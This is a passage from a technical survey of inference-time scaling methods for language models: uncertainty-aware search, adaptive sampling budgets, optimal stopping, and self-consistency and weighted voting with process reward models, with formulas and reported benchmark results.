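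*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes a different system also called UATS and reports less favorable results. This system uses a separate network, the process uncertainty model, trained to predict when the PRM's scores are unreliable. The search samples more continuations where predicted uncertainty is high, whereas standard beam search samples the same number everywhere.

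| | UATS with dropout | UATS with an uncertainty model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | Variation between passes of the PRM | Prediction of a separate network |
| Response to high uncertainty | More scoring of promising partial solutions | More continuations |
| Continuations go mainly to | Partial solutions with high average scores | Uncertain partial solutions |
| Instruction-tuned base models | Better than beam search in all 15 pairs | About equal to beam search |
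| Reasoning models | Not tested | Worse as compute grows |

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports that the process uncertainty model worked well on new examples of the same kind as its training data but did not improve the search. The system only matched standard beam search with instruction-tuned base models. With models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to produce reasoning models, performance consistently got worse as the search used more compute.

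The paper's explanation is that following high scores leads the search to partial solutions unlike those in the training data, and the PRM gives these solutions inflated scores. The process uncertainty model is also a trained network, and its predictions fail on the same unfamiliar text.

Sampling more continuations in uncertain places could make this worse. Suppose 5% of the continuations of an unfamiliar partial solution receive a badly inflated score. A sample of four would include at least one of these 19% of the time, and a sample of 16 would do so 56% of the time. If the same PRM then chooses which to keep, the larger sample gives it more chances to choose an overrated one. The dropout version avoids some of this risk because it generates text mainly where average scores are high and responds to uncertainty with extra scoring, which takes little compute.

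The difference in design may therefore explain why the two systems performed differently on instruction-tuned models, but there are other plausible reasons. Song and colleagues' search outperformed beam search by 1.5 to 2.5 points even without uncertainty estimates, because it divides continuations by score instead of making a hard cut. Averaging over dropout passes may account for some of the remaining improvement, so the uncertainty estimates themselves could have contributed little.

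The decline on reasoning models may also have a cause unrelated to uncertainty. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that beam search with a PRM did not consistently outperform methods without one when models wrote long chains of reasoning. They traced the problem to the quality of the steps, which on average either rose to a peak and then fell, or fell from the start. A search that continues past the peak uses its extra compute on worse steps, even if it estimates the uncertainty of their scores well.

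## Using uncertainty to decide how many answers to sample

Best-of-n usually draws the same number of candidates for every question. If the base model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two samples will include a correct answer 99% of the time, and the other 62 samples in a best-of-64 run add little. If the base model can never answer a question correctly, all 64 samples are wasted, and each one is another wrong answer that the reward model could overrate. A system that could estimate its chance of success in advance could draw fewer samples for the first question and decline to answer the second.

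*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the main early source on matching the sampling budget to question difficulty. It found that the best way to use test-time compute depends on how hard the question is, and that choosing a strategy for each question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-n. On problems where a small model had some success, it could also beat a model 14 times larger by sampling more, at equal total compute. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that the best strategy also depends heavily on the base model and the PRM. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was best in every case.

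### From a chance of success to a number of samples

The chance that the pool contains a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For it to reach a target C, the system needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance of success p | Samples for C = 0.95 | Samples for C = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula covers only what the pool contains, not whether the reward model selects it.

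Overestimating p harms accuracy more than underestimating it. If the true value is 0.05 and the system assumes 0.5, it draws five samples, which contain a correct answer only 23% of the time. The opposite mistake wastes 54 samples but does not lower coverage. The formula also gives the largest budgets to questions the model almost never answers correctly, so n needs an upper limit. Park and colleagues spend the full budget on such questions, but they note that a system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass the question to a stronger model.

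### A cautious estimate of the chance of success

Park and colleagues estimate p before the base model answers, by giving a PRM only the question. The raw scores were far too high. With C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 samples, the formula assigned an average of 1.04 samples to each MATH-500 question. It assigns a single sample only when the estimate is at least 99%, so the PRM evidently scored almost every question as nearly certain to be solved. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the six base models, solves these problems in only 22.6% of attempts, but it received the same average budget as the stronger models because the PRM's input doesn't identify which model will answer.

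To correct this, the researchers sampled solutions to 500 questions from the MATH training set and labeled each partial solution with its share of correct continuations. They then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. This is quantile regression. For quantile β, a prediction r and an observed share p, the training loss is

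β · (p − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β) · (r − p) if r is too high.

With β = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size. The loss is therefore lowest when about 10% of the true values lie below the prediction. The system uses this low estimate as p. If the predicted median for a question is 0.5 and the 10th percentile is 0.2, using the 10th percentile instead of the median raises the number of samples needed at C = 0.99 from 7 to 21.

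The correction reduced the expected calibration error, measured on the median predictions, from 0.10–0.28 to 0.09–0.15 on MATH-500. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, which are much harder than the calibration questions, the error fell from 0.24–0.51 to below 0.10. A model that almost always fails is easy to calibrate, which makes the AIME figures less impressive. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, succeeded in 0.4% of its AIME attempts and had an error of 0.004, but every problem still received the full 64 samples.

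The table compares the adaptive budgets with ordinary best-of-64 on MATH-500. The original PRM still chose the answer in both cases.

| Base model | One sample | Best-of-64 | Adaptive n | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15.0 |
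| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 22.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20.1 |

Adaptive budgets used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The easiest problems received about a quarter as many samples as the hardest. But these averages don't show how much of the saving comes from adapting to each question. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fair comparison is with best-of-15 on every question, which would use the same total number of samples and might also lose little accuracy.

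On AIME, sampling with the cautious estimates still used 91% to 100% of the budget. Accuracy fell for three of the six base models, by up to 8.7 points, and rose for the other three, by up to 7.2. Removing 4% of the samples can hardly explain a loss of 8.7 points (about five problems), so chance probably accounts for much of the change in both directions.

Park and colleagues also used the estimates to narrow a beam search. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.2% with the full search to 85.4% with 40% of the budget. The full search evidently hurt accuracy, which fits the other evidence that PRM-guided search can fail with reasoning models.

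*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) keeps the formula but changes the estimator. Quantile regression predicts only the percentiles chosen in training, and because it fits each one separately, the 50th percentile can come out lower than the 10th. Ma and colleagues instead use conditional optimal transport, which learns a single curve that can only rise from one percentile to the next. They report better calibration than quantile regression for PRMs that already rank answers reliably. In best-of-n with adaptive budgets, their method generally gave higher accuracy than an uncalibrated PRM, but the uncalibrated PRM is a weak baseline when its budget is close to one sample.

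Harder questions don't always need more samples. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a controller that could draw up to eight samples per question used all eight on most GSM8K questions but fewer on many MATH questions, even though GSM8K is the easier set.

### Accepting the first good answer

A system can also decide how many answers to sample as it goes, by stopping at the first one whose score passes a threshold. This can be very efficient when the verifier is good. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), such a rule was tested on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. With about two samples per question, it beat majority voting with early stopping at any budget.

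The more answers are sampled, the more likely a fixed threshold is to let a wrong one through. Suppose the base model cannot solve a question and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. The chance of accepting at least one is 2% after one sample, but 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%, after 64. This adds to the limit that false acceptances already place on any pass/fail verifier. The effect is greatest on questions the model cannot solve, because sampling continues longest on them.

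Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, raise the threshold as the pool grows. Their method first needs a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide. They let the person comparing answers reject all of them, and treat rejection as an extra option with a score of zero. The probability of choosing answer i is then

e^(r_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(r_j)),

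so a positive score means that the answer is more likely to be chosen than rejected.

The system samples in small batches and compares the best score so far with a threshold for the current pool size. To set the thresholds, the researchers collected prompts on which the base model rarely produces an acceptable answer. Let F(r) be the share of answers to these prompts that score at most r. The threshold for n samples solves

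F(τ_n)^n = F(0).

The best of n samples is then as likely to exceed τ_n as a single sample is to exceed zero. If 2% of these answers score above zero, the threshold for 64 samples is a score that only 0.03% exceed. Estimating such an extreme threshold requires at least several thousand scored answers.

The formula fixes the risk at each check, so the total risk over several checks is somewhat higher. With L equal batches, the chance of never passing a threshold is F(0) raised to the power 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L. In the 2% example, the chance of accepting an answer is 3.0% with two batches and 5.3% with eight, far below the 73% for a fixed threshold over 64 samples.

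In a small experiment, a 270-million-parameter Gemma model continued film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and simulated choices replaced human ones. With ordinary best-of-n, the average true reward increased with n, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as acceptable also rose, from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32. The table compares best-of-32 with two batches of 16, using either the rising thresholds or a fixed threshold of zero.

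| Rule | Acceptable answers approved | Unacceptable answers approved | Acceptable answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 |
| Rising thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 548 |
| Fixed threshold of zero | 1,510 | 225 | 73 |

The rising thresholds reduced wrongly approved answers by 70%, from 210 to 63. They also cut the share of acceptable answers that the system approved from 95.4% to 65.7%, losing about three good answers for each bad one avoided. That may be worthwhile when a person can handle the rejected cases, but it isn't when the user gets no answer. The fixed threshold reduced average time by 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with slightly more unacceptable answers than best-of-32. The gains in safety and speed therefore came from different settings.

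### Stopping when another sample is not worth its cost

Optimal stopping compares the benefit of another sample with its cost, rather than checking whether the current answer is good enough. The standard model is Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A person pays a price c to open each box, which holds an unknown prize, and keeps only the best prize. In best-of-n, each box is a candidate answer, the prize is its proxy score, and c is the cost of one more sample.

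If the score distribution is known and sampling has no upper limit, the best rule is a fixed threshold τ that satisfies

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the score of the next candidate. The left side is the expected improvement from one more sample when the best score so far is τ. Below τ, another sample is worth its cost, and above τ it isn't.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.005. The expected improvement from one more sample is (1 − τ)²/2, which equals c when the threshold τ is 0.9. The system needs ten samples on average to pass this threshold, and the score it accepts averages 0.95. Best-of-n reaches an average of n/(n + 1), so it needs 19 samples for the same result. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) shows that even this ideal rule always saves less than half of the samples when both methods reach the same average score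 quantile. Against best-of-40, the maximum saving is 48.75%.

In practice the system has to learn the score distribution from the same samples it is choosing among. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) draw a minimum number of samples, then fit a curve to the scores above the median. They use an optimistic estimate of the stopping threshold, which makes early stopping less likely. Since score scales differ between prompts, they measure each answer against the estimated 99th percentile of scores for its prompt. On 200 prompts about general instructions, helpfulness and harmlessness, with base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rule matched best-of-n on this measure with 15% to 35% fewer samples.

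*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. After three samples, it updates its estimates with every new score. It stops sampling when the best score is far above the mean, or when the scores vary so little that a much better one is unlikely. The second condition also ends sampling on questions where every answer scores about equally badly.

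On a mix of MATH, AIME and AMC competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 samples, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32. Llama-3.2-3B reached 32.8% with an average of 15.8 samples, compared with 33.4% for best-of-32. Qwen's 80% saving could exceed the limit of one half because the adaptive rule accepted slightly lower scores and could move samples between questions. When Wan and colleagues compared the methods at equal average sample counts, their rule was more accurate.

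Sampling one candidate at a time has a cost that these counts leave out, since best-of-n can generate its whole pool in parallel. In the Llama experiment, batches of eight made the adaptive rule 2.85 times as fast but raised the average from 15.8 to 19.4 samples. Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches. If the best answer in the first batch is at score quantile u, the expected improvement from a second batch of m is

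m/(m + 1) − u + u^(m+1)/(m + 1).

For u = 0.95 and m = 20, this is 0.019, so the second batch is worthwhile if each sample costs 0.0005, but not if it costs 0.001. In simulations, the rule used 25.0% fewer samples than best-of-40 when it knew the score distribution and 10.1% fewer when it had to estimate it. When waiting time also counted as a cost, savings ranged from zero, on a server where large batches take no longer than small ones, to 28.2% on a heavily loaded one.

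### What the stopping rules assume

These rules assume that candidates are independent and that the upper tail of the scores has a known general shape. Kalayci and colleagues fit an exponential distribution to e^score, so their curve also depends on the units of the score. The fit was reasonable for the two reward models in their tests, whose scores for a typical prompt had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0. Jacobson and colleagues found that for ArmoRM, whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.01, the same curve's errors were more than 1.5 times as large without rescaling the scores as with it.

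These rules also make a more serious assumption, that a higher score means a better answer. The uncertainty they use is about the next candidate's score, and a wide spread of scores favors more sampling whether it comes from real differences in quality or from errors in the reward model. In the earlier model where true reward and error have equal variance, the expected gain in true reward is only half the expected gain in score, so the rule keeps sampling until the expected gain in true reward is half the minimum meant to justify another sample. If the highest scores belong to worse answers, the extra samples lower the true reward.

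*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that, with OASST as the reward model on GSM8K, the proxy score kept rising with n for three base models while accuracy peaked and then fell. No stopping rule based on the score alone could have found that peak. The paper's method instead uses a shared pool of samples to estimate how well best-of-n performs at each candidate n, which requires feedback on true quality. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated reward model can make their rule stop at the wrong point. They suggest adding the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to the estimates, but leave this to future work. This would still miss errors that all the models in the ensemble share.

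## How self-consistency and weighted voting choose an answer

Best-of-n relies on the single highest score in the pool. Voting uses the whole pool, because it counts how many candidates reach the same final answer. The basic method is self-consistency, also called majority voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022:

1. Sample n candidates and extract the final answer from each, ignoring the reasoning.
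2. Group answers that are equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
3. Return the answer with the most candidates.

Self-consistency can greatly improve accuracy without a reward model. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct solved 63.3% of MATH-500 problems when it always took the most likely token, and 77.7% with a vote over 50 samples.

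Weighted voting combines the count with a reward model. It adds up the proxy scores of the candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The two voting rules and best-of-n can choose three different answers from the same ten candidates:

| Final answer | Proxy scores | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 five times | **5** | 1.5 | 0.3 |
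| Y | 0.7 three times | 3 | **2.1** | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.95 and 0.2 | 2 | 1.15 | **0.95** |

Self-consistency returns X, weighted voting returns Y, and best-of-n returns Z.

Adding the same constant to every score can also change the result of weighted voting, but not of best-of-n. With 1 added to every score in the table, best-of-n would still return Z, but the totals for X and Y would become 6.5 and 5.1, so the weighted vote would change from Y to X. The larger the constant, the more closely weighted voting resembles a plain count. Reward models trained on preference pairs have no natural zero point, so developers have to convert their scores before using them as weights. PRM scores between 0 and 1 are more suitable as weights.

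### What happens in a large pool

Let p_k be the probability that the base model gives final answer k, with k = 1 for the correct answer. As n grows, answer k's share of the votes approaches p_k, so self-consistency returns the base model's most common answer.

How quickly this happens depends on the margin between the correct answer and its closest rival. To compare the correct answer with a rival k, count each candidate as +1 if it gives answer k, −1 if it gives the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The rival can win only if the sum is at least zero. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent variables, limits the probability of that to (1 − (√p_1 − √p_k)²)^n. Adding up the rivals gives the result in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*. If the correct answer is the most common one, the chance that the vote misses it is at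 most

Σ e^(−n(√p_1 − √p_k)²), summed over all wrong answers.

Since (√p_1 − √p_k)² is at least (p_1 − p_k)²/2, the error falls exponentially in n times the squared margin. If the correct answer has a probability of 60%, its main rival has 20%, and all other answers are rare, the bound guarantees 95% accuracy with 28 samples. If the top two probabilities are 40% and 30%, the same guarantee takes 418. The bound is conservative, and by a normal approximation, about 190 samples would be enough in the second case.

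If a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, the same kind of bound applies to the accuracy, which falls toward zero as the number of votes grows. With the correct answer at 30% and a wrong one at 40%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over a very large pool is almost never right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common. Accuracy can rise above that limit before falling back to it, because it improves quickly on questions where the correct answer has a clear lead and declines slowly on those where a wrong answer leads narrowly. *Best-of-Majority* cites a 2024 study by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues that observed such a rise and fall.

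For weighted voting, let p_k be the frequency of answer k and μ_k the average proxy score of candidates with that answer. After n samples, the total for answer k is about n·p_k·μ_k, so with enough samples, weighted voting chooses the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. That answer can be wrong even if the reward model gives the correct answer a much higher average score. For example, a correct answer with a frequency of 10% and an average score of 0.9 has a product of 0.09. It loses to a wrong answer with a frequency of 60% and an average score of 0.2, which has a product of 0.12.

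Wu and colleagues conclude that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than self-consistency whenever the reward model scores correct solutions higher on average, but that condition is too weak to guarantee it. For example, the correct answer might have a frequency of 40% and an average score of 0.6, while two wrong answers have frequencies of 30% each and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Wrong candidates then average 0.5, less than correct ones, but weighted voting returns the first wrong answer (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 against 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), while self-consistency returns the correct one. With positive scores, weighted voting is certain to match self-consistency in the limit only if the correct answer's average score is at least as high as that of every wrong answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting consistently did better than self-consistency, so such cases were evidently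 too rare to reverse the result.

Best-of-n has a different limit because it does not count votes. Like Yano and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that when scores are normally distributed, the answer whose scores have the largest spread eventually wins as n grows, however rare that answer is.

### What agreement measures

Voting also gives an implicit estimate of uncertainty, because the leading answer's share of the votes reflects the base model's confidence. Unlike an ensemble of reward models, this estimate needs no extra training, but it measures the base model's uncertainty rather than the reward model's.

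Voting also limits the influence of any single candidate. In the earlier example, where 5% of candidates were correct, a few overrated answers limited best-of-64 to 28% accuracy. If the wrong candidates all have different final answers, two correct candidates are enough to win a plain vote, and 84% of 64-candidate pools contain at least two. Weighted voting keeps some of this protection if scores lie between 0 and 1, because one candidate can add at most 1 to an answer's total. With unbounded scores, one extreme value can still decide the result.

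The protection depends on wrong candidates disagreeing. If 10% of candidates in the same example made the same mistake, the plain vote would usually return that mistake, and a larger pool would make that even more likely. Agreement cannot show whether the candidates share a correct method or a misconception.

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, drew 128 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All 128 answers were correct for more than half of the problems and all were wrong for about 100, so on these problems the selection rule could not affect whether the chosen answer was correct. On the remaining problems, majority voting often failed when the correct answer appeared fewer than 20 times. Best-of-n with a PRM found some of these rare correct answers, but it also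 made mistakes where the correct answer had a large majority.

Han and colleagues therefore tested two mixtures of the rules. The first returns the most common answer if at least half of the candidates agree, and otherwise uses best-of-n. The second rescales the answers' frequencies and average scores to run from 0 to 1, adds the two for each answer, and returns the answer with the highest sum. For the ten candidates above, the first mixture returns X, which has exactly half of the votes, and the second returns Y. Both mixtures did better than self-consistency and best-of-n with all three PRMs tested, and the second was usually more reliable. Han and colleagues warn that including the vote may not help, and could reduce accuracy, on tasks where voting alone does badly.

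### Which weights to use

Raw scores are the simplest weights, but they are not generally the best ones. Suppose several voters choose between answers A and B, and voter i is right with probability p_i. A vote for A is then p_i/(1 − p_i) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. If the voters' errors are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore a weighted vote with the weights

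w_i = log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ).

These are called log-odds weights, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the full derivation. A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first voter outweighs five of the second kind but not six. If the weights were the accuracies themselves, two of the weaker voters would outvote the stronger one. A voter who is right half the time has no influence, and a vote from one who is usually wrong counts against the answer it supports.

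In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend this to K possible answers, where the weight becomes log((K − 1)p_i/(1 − p_i)). They prove that no other rule is more accurate when the voters' accuracies are known and their errors are independent given the correct answer. Shuffling the answer labels ensures that no wrong label is more likely than another. The group is then more accurate than its best member, unless that member's weight at least equals the combined weight of all the others.

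If all voters are equally accurate, the best weights are equal, and Ai and colleagues conclude that a plain vote is optimal for repeated samples from one model. Equal weights make sense when nothing distinguishes the samples, but the theorem also requires independent errors. Samples from one model don't meet that condition, because they all depend on how hard the question is for that model. A model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would get all 128 samples correct about four times in ten trillion attempts. Han and colleagues saw all 128 samples correct on more than half of their problems.

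Ordinary samples also have no accuracy record, since each exists for only one question. Dufour and colleagues created lasting voters by adding a different fixed random bias to the model's token logits for each voter. They tested 1,000 such voters on 200 labeled examples and kept the best 50, which voted with equal weights. Their vote reached 81.3% on MATH-500, compared with 77.7% for ordinary sampling. Filtering out poor voters mattered more with weaker models.

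A reward model provides another way to tell samples apart. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight for a candidate with PRM score s:

w = log( f(s | correct) / f(s | wrong) ) + log( q(m − 1) / (1 − q) ).

Here f is the density of scores among correct or wrong solutions, q is the base model's accuracy on the question, and m is the number of distinct answers. The derivation again assumes independent samples and treats all wrong answers as equally likely.

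The first term is negative if the score is more typical of wrong solutions than of correct ones, so a badly scored candidate can count against its own answer. The second term is the same for every candidate and depends on how hard the question is. With m = 5 and q = 0.1, the second term is negative (−0.81) because, under the formula's assumptions, each wrong answer is more common (22.5%) than the correct one (10%).

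Neither term is known in practice, so Kuang and colleagues also tested two simpler weights, each with a single offset b:

- logit weights, log(s/(1 − s)) − log(b/(1 − b))
- linear weights, s − b

In both, a score below b counts against the answer, which can correct the failure described above. With linear weights and b = 0.1, the correct answer's product becomes 0.10 × 0.8, or 0.08, and the wrong answer's product falls to 0.60 × 0.1, or 0.06. The offset b also determines how closely the rule resembles a plain vote. For the ten candidates, linear weights return X if b is below −0.3, Y if b is between −0.3 and 0.95, and Z if b is above 0.95.

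The researchers chose b by testing values on questions with correctness labels, 1,000 of them for MATH. The best value was positive for every base model. The table shows accuracy on other MATH questions with 32 samples per question, averaged over five base models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The last column uses the full formula with the correctness labels of the test answers, which a real system would not have.

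| PRM | Plain vote | Raw scores | Linear weights | Logit weights | Full formula with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 59.4% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

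A plain vote ignores the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The last row evidently comes from partly different data, but comparisons within a row are still useful.

Logit weights improved on raw scores by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Most of the gain came from two of the five base models. With Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, logit weights added 5.2 and 6.1 points for the two DeepSeek models and at most 0.6 for the others. An offset therefore helps some pairs of base model and PRM more than others, and developers have to find the offset for their own pair.

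Estimating both terms of the full formula from labeled data did worse than choosing a single offset. The estimates of q were wrong by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs, and the best relationship between score and weight varied a lot between questions. In a test on eleven subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, logit weights averaged 58.8% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for raw scores and 54.6% for a plain vote. When the researchers chose the offset on one subject and used it on the others, logit weights kept most of their advantage over the plain vote but beat raw scores by only 0.6 points.

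### Weights from the base model's own confidence

The base model can also supply the weights for voting. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. This is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. The researchers average this confidence over a whole solution, its least confident stretches, or its last 2,048 tokens.

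Three reasoning models of 8 to 120 billion parameters were tested on difficult competition mathematics and science questions, with 512 samples per question. Weighting votes by average confidence, rather than counting them equally, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in the 14 reported combinations of model and test. The effect was probably small because the weights differed little between candidates, so the result was almost the same as a plain vote.

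Discarding candidates had a much larger effect. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings, accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 combinations and fell in three. The largest gain, from 69.6% to 83.9%, was for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. On the same set, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%, or about one problem. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to wrong solutions with high confidence, which the filter favors. Keeping the top 90% was safer but improved accuracy little in most cases.

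*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) uses only the order of the confidence scores. In its Borda vote, the most confident of n candidates gets n^p votes, the next gets (n − 1)^p, and so on down to 1. With p = 0, this is self-consistency, and a large p gives almost all the influence to the top candidate. If the vote ranks the ten candidates by proxy score instead, it returns X for p = 0, Y for p = 1 and Z for p = 6. On MATH, the Borda vote with the best p was more accurate than a plain vote or a sum of the confidence scores.

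Results for "confidence-weighted voting" are not always comparable, because papers use slightly different weights, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out.

### Stopping a vote early

A vote is often decided before the system has drawn all its samples. Once one answer has 33 of 64 possible votes, the remaining samples cannot change the outcome. Most systems stop earlier, when further samples are unlikely to change it.

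Adaptive Consistency, a 2023 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, compares the top two answers after each sample. With a prior that favors neither answer, the probability that the leader is truly more common is 96.9% at 4–0 but only 91.0% at 6–2, so a 95% threshold would stop sampling at 4–0 but not at 6–2. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, introduced by Yiwei Li and colleagues in 2024, samples in small batches and stops when every answer in a batch agrees. *Best-of-∞* (2025) aims for the answer that would win a vote over infinitely many samples. It decides when the current leader is likely to be that answer using a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the votes so far.

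On the many MATH problems where Han and colleagues got the same answer 128 times, the 95% rule would have stopped after four samples. Unlike stopping by proxy score, these rules do not depend on a reward model. But they can only predict the result of the full vote, so if the base model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, they stop just as quickly and return it.

Fu and colleagues combine early stopping with their confidence filter. Their system completes 16 solutions, uses them to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any new solution whose confidence drops below that threshold. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the total weight. The system generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 samples on four mathematics competitions when the threshold was set so that only the most confident 10% of the first solutions met it. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8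 percentage points.

### Scoring only the common answers

*Best-of-Majority* uses frequency as a filter before it uses the reward model:

1. Sample n candidates and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest proxy score.

In the example where weighted voting failed, a 5% threshold keeps both the correct answer, which got 10% of the votes, and the wrong one, which got 60%. The correct answer then wins because votes no longer count and its score is higher.

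The paper proves that weighted voting can have a large regret even if the reward model is exact. Suppose the correct answer has a true reward of 1 and a frequency of 20%, and a wrong answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a frequency of 80%. Multiplying reward by frequency gives 0.20 for the correct answer and 0.40 for the wrong one, so a large pool returns the wrong answer and loses half of the possible reward, and adding samples makes this more likely.

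The proof requires that some wrong answers deserve partial credit. If exact rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every wrong answer totals zero, and weighted voting with raw scores succeeds whenever the pool contains a correct answer. The proof also requires positive weights, so it does not cover Kuang and colleagues' rules, in which a low score counts against an answer. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to using raw scores as weights than to weighted voting in general.

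The filter helps because a reward model can't be very wrong about a common answer without having a large average error. If ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error, an answer with probability α adds at least α times the squared error on that answer to the mean, so the error on it is at most ε/√α. With ε = 0.01, the error could be 1, the largest possible, for an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples, but it is at most 0.1 for any answer with a probability of at least 1%.

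This is a form of pessimistic selection that uses rarity as the measure of uncertainty. It doesn't penalize common answers and removes rare ones, so it also loses a correct answer that is too rare. The paper's theoretical threshold is 75% of the correct answer's probability, which a developer would not know. With that threshold and enough samples, the regret stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Unlike with best-of-n, a larger n doesn't weaken this guarantee.

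The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the base model and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. Each answer's score was the average score of all candidates that gave it, even in the version with no threshold, which the paper calls best-of-n. Ordinary best-of-n would use the single highest score. Among the ten candidates above, the averaged version returns Y rather than Z. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, using a pool of 500 samples per problem.

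| Rule | One answer returned | Ten answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| α = 0.003 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| α = 0.005 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| α = 0.015 | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| Self-consistency | 86.4% | 90.0% |

When the system may return ten answers, it succeeds if any of them is correct, and the choice of rule hardly matters. With a single answer, the lowest threshold raised accuracy by 2.4 points. In a pool of 500, that threshold removes only answers that occur once, so much of the accuracy lost without a threshold came from such answers with high scores. The best threshold beat self-consistency by 1.0 point, or five problems, but the paper compared thresholds on the same test problems. On AIME problems, accuracy without a threshold tended to fall as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000 samples. Best-of-Majority stayed fairly stable and did better than both alternatives from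 200 samples onward.

### When answers cannot be matched

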